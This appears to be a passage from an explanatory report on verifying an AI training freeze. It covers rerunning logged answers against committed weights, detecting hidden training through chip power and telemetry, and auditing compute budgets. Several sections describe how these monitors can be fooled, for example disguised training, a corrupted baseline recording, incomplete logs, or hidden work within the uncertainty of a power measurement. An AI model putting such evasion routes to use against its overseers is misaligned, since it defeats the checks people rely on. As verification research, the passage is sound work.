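The rerun is often three to five times faster than the original, because the model generates an answer one token at a time, while the auditor already has the whole answer and can process all its tokens together. If the model trains on its input while processing it, the auditor would also have to repeat those temporary updates.

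### Why an honest rerun can differ

Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result. If a machine keeps three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding 0.4 + 0.4 first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A language model does billions of such additions, in an order that depends on the chip, the software and how many requests the chip is handling at once. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which one large model answered the same prompt 1,000 times, always choosing its most likely token, and produced 80 different answers.

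Karvonen and colleagues accept some disagreement between the provider's tokens and the auditor's, and measure whether there is too much. The auditor uses the provider's random seed, which removes most of the freedom in choosing tokens. With the seed shared, over 98 per cent of tokens matched in tests on three models with 8 to 30 billion weights. When a token differs, the auditor scores how strongly the committed model preferred another one, and averages the scores over many tokens.

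To test this, the researchers secretly degraded the models. The test detected rounding of the weights to four bits almost perfectly within 300 tokens (a score above 0.999, where 1 is perfect), at a false alarm rate of 1 per cent. Detecting a subtler change, storing the model's working data less precisely, took roughly 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. The test was less sensitive when the two sides used different chips. With the 30-billion-weight model, after the researchers allowed for legitimate differences between Nvidia's A100 and H200 chips, the standard score could no longer reliably detect a small change in the randomness of the answers, though it could when both sides used the same equipment.

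These experiments tested rounding and faulty token selection, but not further training. One night's update might change the model's answers less than four-bit rounding does, and nobody has published how many tokens an auditor would need to detect it.

Exact recomputation could settle that. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) found that most of the apparent randomness is predictable. The auditor needs to know the type of chip, the exact weights, how the developer divided the model between chips, the software versions and the number of requests processed together at each step. Given these, repeated runs matched to the last bit, without special settings that slow the service. The exceptions, including Kimi-K2-Thinking, a relative of Composer's base model, used an operation that adds numbers in whatever order they arrive.

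The auditor does not need the same chips as the developer. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates every rounding step of four types of Nvidia chip. In tests on blocks of a model with 4 billion weights, it reproduced the intermediate results exactly. A developer could log a hash of the model's internal values near the end of each answer, and the auditor could recompute it and see whether it matches. Almost any update to the weights should change that hash, though Cankaya did not test altered weights.

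Developers could also make their own systems more predictable. According to *LLM-42* (2026), the widely used serving programs vLLM and SGLang have adopted modes that always add numbers in the same order, which slows them somewhat. Cankaya puts the slowdown in an earlier version of this approach at about 20 per cent, while DeepSeek reports very little slowdown for its V4 models. These modes do not by themselves ensure that different chips produce identical results. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) presents a method that does so on three generations of Nvidia chips, but only for the linear layers, which account for most of a model's arithmetic.

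### How many answers to check

An auditor cannot rerun every conversation and does not have to. If a share *a* of answers comes from altered weights, and a rerun exposes such an answer with probability *d*, the chance of at least one detection in *n* randomly chosen answers is

1 − (1 − a × d)ⁿ

Suppose 1 per cent of answers come from altered weights and a rerun exposes half of those. Each check then has a 0.5 per cent chance of detecting altered weights, so the chance of no detection in 600 checks is 0.995⁶⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. Checking 600 answers therefore gives about a 95 per cent chance of at least one detection, whether the company served a million answers or a billion.

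| Answers from altered weights | Altered answers that a rerun exposes | Checks for a 95% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| All | Half | 5 |
| 10% | Half | 59 |
| 1% | All | About 300 |
| 1% | Half | About 600 |
| 0.1% | Half | About 6,000 |

A company that kept a loop like Composer's running during a freeze would normally send new weights to all users, so a handful of reruns could reveal the updates. The 1 per cent case is more like a small A/B test.

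False alarms matter more as the share of altered answers falls. If a rerun wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest answers, 600 honest answers produce about six flags. If 1 per cent of the answers were altered, the auditor would expect about nine. An honest company would still get nine or more flags about 15 per cent of the time, so the count alone would not justify an accusation. Exact recomputation avoids this problem because an honest answer should always match if the log is accurate.

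The log also has to be complete, since a random sample cannot include an answer that the company never recorded. The auditor can test this by using the service as an ordinary customer, then looking for its requests in the log. If 1 per cent of answers were missing, about 300 such requests would give the auditor a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one gap.

The computation is cheap. Cankaya considers 3,200 samples of 6,000 tokens each, enough to catch a company that misreports 0.1 per cent of its answers with 96 per cent probability if every false answer fails the rerun. For a model with 100 billion active parameters, rerunning them takes

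2 × (100 × 10⁹) × 3,200 × 6,000 = 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

For the hypothetical service described earlier, this is about 0.002 per cent of a day's computation. Cankaya estimates that tens to hundreds of ordinary processors could run such checks continuously without AI chips.

### Keeping the weights secret

The greater difficulty is that the auditor must run the weights, which may be a company's most valuable secret, on conversations that customers consider private. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose rerunning work in a data centre that both sides trust, and call this "a tall order". Another option is a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved and hides each side's data from the other. Scher and Thiergart expected minimal versions soon but doubted that existing chips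 could withstand an attack by a determined state. A national regulator checking a domestic company might accept weaker protection, or work on the company's premises.

Cryptographic proofs would let an auditor check an answer without holding the weights. The developer commits to the weights, runs the model and produces a proof that the answer follows from those weights. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), this took 5.4 hours of preparation for Llama-2-70B, which has 70 billion weights, and another 13.9 hours for one recorded run. An ordinary processor then checked the proof in 46 seconds. To save time, the proof covered only five of the 163 parts of the calculation. Even with this shortcut, one machine would need almost a year to produce proofs for 600 answers. This is far too slow for routine checks, though a developer might accept the delay for a few disputed answers.

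### What users can notice by themselves

Customers without special access can detect many changes to a hosted model. Some services report the probabilities a model gives to possible next tokens, so a customer can ask the same question regularly and watch for a jump in those probabilities. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports 37 suspected changes found this way, on 29 hosted models from seven providers. The method costs $0.14 a year in tokens, compared with $146 and $332 for two alternatives. When the researchers asked some providers about suspected changes, Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

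Many services show only the text of an answer. For these, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) presents a method that uses prompts where the model is almost undecided between two next tokens. A tiny change to the model can then change the mix of answers the customer sees. In tests, this worked about as well as methods that use probabilities, at a thirtieth of the cost of the next best text-only method.

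A customer who sees a jump in a model's output probabilities cannot tell from the jump alone whether the weights changed. The probabilities also depend on everything in the model's context, including a system prompt that customers cannot see. A customer tracking GPT-4o during its repair in April 2025 might have noticed both the new system prompt and the return to earlier weights, but could not have told which was which.

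A model's output can change for reasons other than new weights. The statistical test in *You've Changed* (2025) compares text samples from different dates, but it also reacts to extra instructions inserted into the prompt. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) list new safety policies, changes to the serving system and ordinary randomness as other possible causes. In one of their tests, a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every check one day and failed one the next. They suspected an unannounced infrastructure change, but with only a few runs per prompt, chance could also explain the result.

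The absence of a jump doesn't prove that the weights are frozen either, because an update may barely change the answers to a customer's test prompts. User tests are most useful as an easy way to identify which hours an auditor should sample more heavily. If the model is open-weight, users can also download the original weights and rerun the answers themselves, as Karvonen and colleagues did in a small study of companies that host Llama 3.1 8B.

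### Looking for a copy in training

A company could pass every rerun while training a copy of the model in another building. It could use the copy internally or release it when the freeze ended. To rule this out, inspectors have to find the relevant chips and determine what they are being used for.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that chips already under inspection are easier to manage than hidden ones. If monitoring leaves doubt about a facility, inspectors can have its power cut and confirm that it stays off. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to remain possible even if dangerous training comes to need much less computation, because inspectors monitor each chip individually. Hidden chips become harder to find as the computation needed for dangerous training falls. Satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100 chips. Of the world's 20.2 million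 leading AI chips, Epoch AI used public information to trace 15.7 million to their owners, but matched only 15 per cent to particular buildings.

Updates to a released model need far fewer than 10,000 chips. At the speed the MIRI team assumes for an H100, about 50 H100s could do the arithmetic for one of the illustrative Composer cycles in five hours. Holding a trillion weights in memory during training would take more chips, but still far too few to spot by satellite. A freeze on small updates therefore depends on knowing where chips went when they were sold.

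A secret training project also needs engineers, who could report it, and Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to work well. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) point to the US whistleblower programme for securities fraud, which pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting penalties. They warn that a determined organisation could stop its staff from contacting inspectors, and suggest regular in-person interviews.

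### Telling training from serving on a chip

Unlike serving, training includes a backward calculation and an optimizer update, which changes the weights. These steps use different parts of a chip and draw different amounts of power.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a sensor around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. From 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 other uses, their program distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy on models it had not seen before. The clearest sign of training was a brief drop in power during the optimizer update, which mostly moves data in and out of memory. Some disguised training was harder to recognise, but the disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent.

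Every modern Nvidia chip reports its power, temperature and memory use. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used a program that identified training from nine such readings, taken once a second, with 98.2 per cent accuracy across nine types of chip. Accuracy was 43 to 87 per cent when training was hidden by the hardest disguises that the program had not been trained on. The program also mistook other work for training about 3 per cent of the time, so a check of 10,000 chips that were only serving models might raise 300 false alarms. The suspected party controls the equipment that produces the readings, so the method needs hardware that prevents tampering.

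Inspectors do not need to recognise every kind of training if they record what permitted work looks like and investigate anything else. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested such a monitor on one chip. It detected all 188 periods of training hidden among ordinary serving, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. If the operator corrupts the recording of permitted work, the monitor can miss training without any sign of a problem, so inspectors would have to witness the recording and test the monitor with known training.

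An alarm from Kimpson's monitor means the chip did something undeclared, which could be harmless. The monitor also raised alarms for a training program that discarded every update and so left the model unchanged. The experiment used a model with 168 million weights, thousands of times fewer than Composer has. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) covers whole sites but uses simulated power readings.

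### Why reinforcement learning blurs the line

None of the three experiments on real chips included RL. On the chip, generating an RL attempt is the same kind of work as answering a customer.

By the usual rule of thumb, generating a token takes a third of the arithmetic needed to train on it, but generation uses chips less efficiently. If generation is three to five times slower per operation, a chip spends 1 to 1.7 times as long generating a token as training on it. Many RL runs also include attempts that are never used for training. If separate groups of chips handle generation and training, an inspector who checks an RL run's chips one by one could correctly find that most of them are doing inference.

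In a live training loop like Composer's, the same sessions that serve users also generate the training data. No sensor can show whether the company will later train on a session, because the company decides that after the chip has finished running it. Inspectors would have to find the chips that calculate the weight updates, or track the session data.

Scher and Thiergart favour limiting the connections between groups of chips. Chips within a group of, say, 128 could exchange data freely, but the group's link to the outside would have only enough bandwidth for text. This would obstruct a large pre-training run, where distant chips have to exchange huge numbers of corrections to the weights. RL needs less bandwidth between groups, because text travels one way and occasional, compact weight updates like Cursor's travel the other. Scher and Thiergart wrote mainly about pre-training and acknowledged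 that agreements might later have to focus on post-training or inference.

### How ready the methods are

In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that countries could verify many agreements fairly soon if they allowed enough access, but that most of the technical methods needed years of work. They thought it was difficult to identify a workload from its power use when a state was trying to hide it. The 2026 experiments are encouraging on that point, but they used single chips or small groups, and none involved an opponent with a state's resources.

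| Method | What it can establish | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Rerunning logged answers | The served model matches the committed weights | Works in tests on open models; needs complete logs and a trusted place to run the weights |
| Cryptographic proof | The same, without showing the weights to the auditor | Far too slow for regular use |
| Tracking by customers | Something about the service changed | Usable now; cannot identify the cause |
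| External power sensors | A chip is training, or doing undeclared work | Tested on single chips, without RL |
| Built-in chip readings | A chip is training | Tested on up to eight chips together; needs tamper-proof readings |
| Limits on connections | A group of chips cannot join a large training run | Scher and Thiergart expect minor changes to existing equipment to be enough |
| Inspection and shutdown | Known chips are present and switched off | Possible now where inspectors have access |

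### Which rule is easiest to check

Under a full freeze, one hash remains valid for the whole pause, so auditors can collect samples for months and compare them all with the same weights. If the rule allows a return to older checkpoints, the company can register their hashes in advance. Searching for a hidden copy is also simplest if the freeze covers every model at a site, because any sign of training is a reason to investigate. If the company may still train other models, a power sensor can't show which model's weights are changing, and inspectors would need access to the training code or the checkpoints.

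A rule could instead allow updates on fixed dates, such as the first of each month. The company would register a new hash before each release, and auditors would treat the time between dates as a short freeze. With 600 reruns a month, they would check 7,200 answers a year. If Composer's developer registered every five-hour version separately, 600 reruns per version would come to about a million reruns and 1,750 hashes a year. The reruns would still take little compute, but somebody would have to transfer, verify and protect a new set of weights almost five times a day.

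Fixed dates also give safety testers a version that will not change while they examine it. A company could confine its training to three declared days before each release, and inspectors could investigate any training they detected at other times. But the dates limit only how often the model changes. A single monthly update could be very large, so the rule would need a separate limit on the size or effects of each update. Urgent repairs would need an exception, and each repaired version would need its own registered hash.

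Allowing updates at any time within a compute budget is the hardest rule to check. A new hash of the weights is no longer evidence of a violation, so inspectors have to measure how much training took place, which is harder than detecting whether any did. They also need a rule on whether the compute used to generate outputs counts toward the budget.

Power meters give only a rough measure of computation. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, explain that the energy per operation varies with the number format, the data and the chip's settings, all of which the operator controls. From measurements on Nvidia A100 chips, they calculate that inspectors with only a power reading might be unable to rule out hidden work equal to 116 per cent of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100 per cent because hidden work may use a faster number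 format. If inspectors can also rerun the declared work and impose further restrictions, the figure falls to 5.9 per cent.

Even an uncertainty of 5.9 per cent is large compared with a small update. Suppose the hypothetical service uses 4 × 10²³ FLOP a day, half of its chips' capacity. The uncertainty would be about 2.4 × 10²² FLOP, enough for 40 of its nightly updates. A budget of 10²² FLOP a month would be smaller than the possible error in one day's measurement.

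A company could make the budget easier to check by registering a hash and a compute total for every update. Auditors would pick a few updates at random, repeat the training from the earlier weights and check whether they get the later ones. Repeating one update in a hundred would take about 1 per cent of the compute spent on updates. Exact repetition is less proven for training than for inference, because some common training software adds numbers in an unpredictable order. Cankaya notes that predictable alternatives exist. Repeating the training would expose false statements about registered updates, but auditors would still need the chip inspections to find undeclared training.
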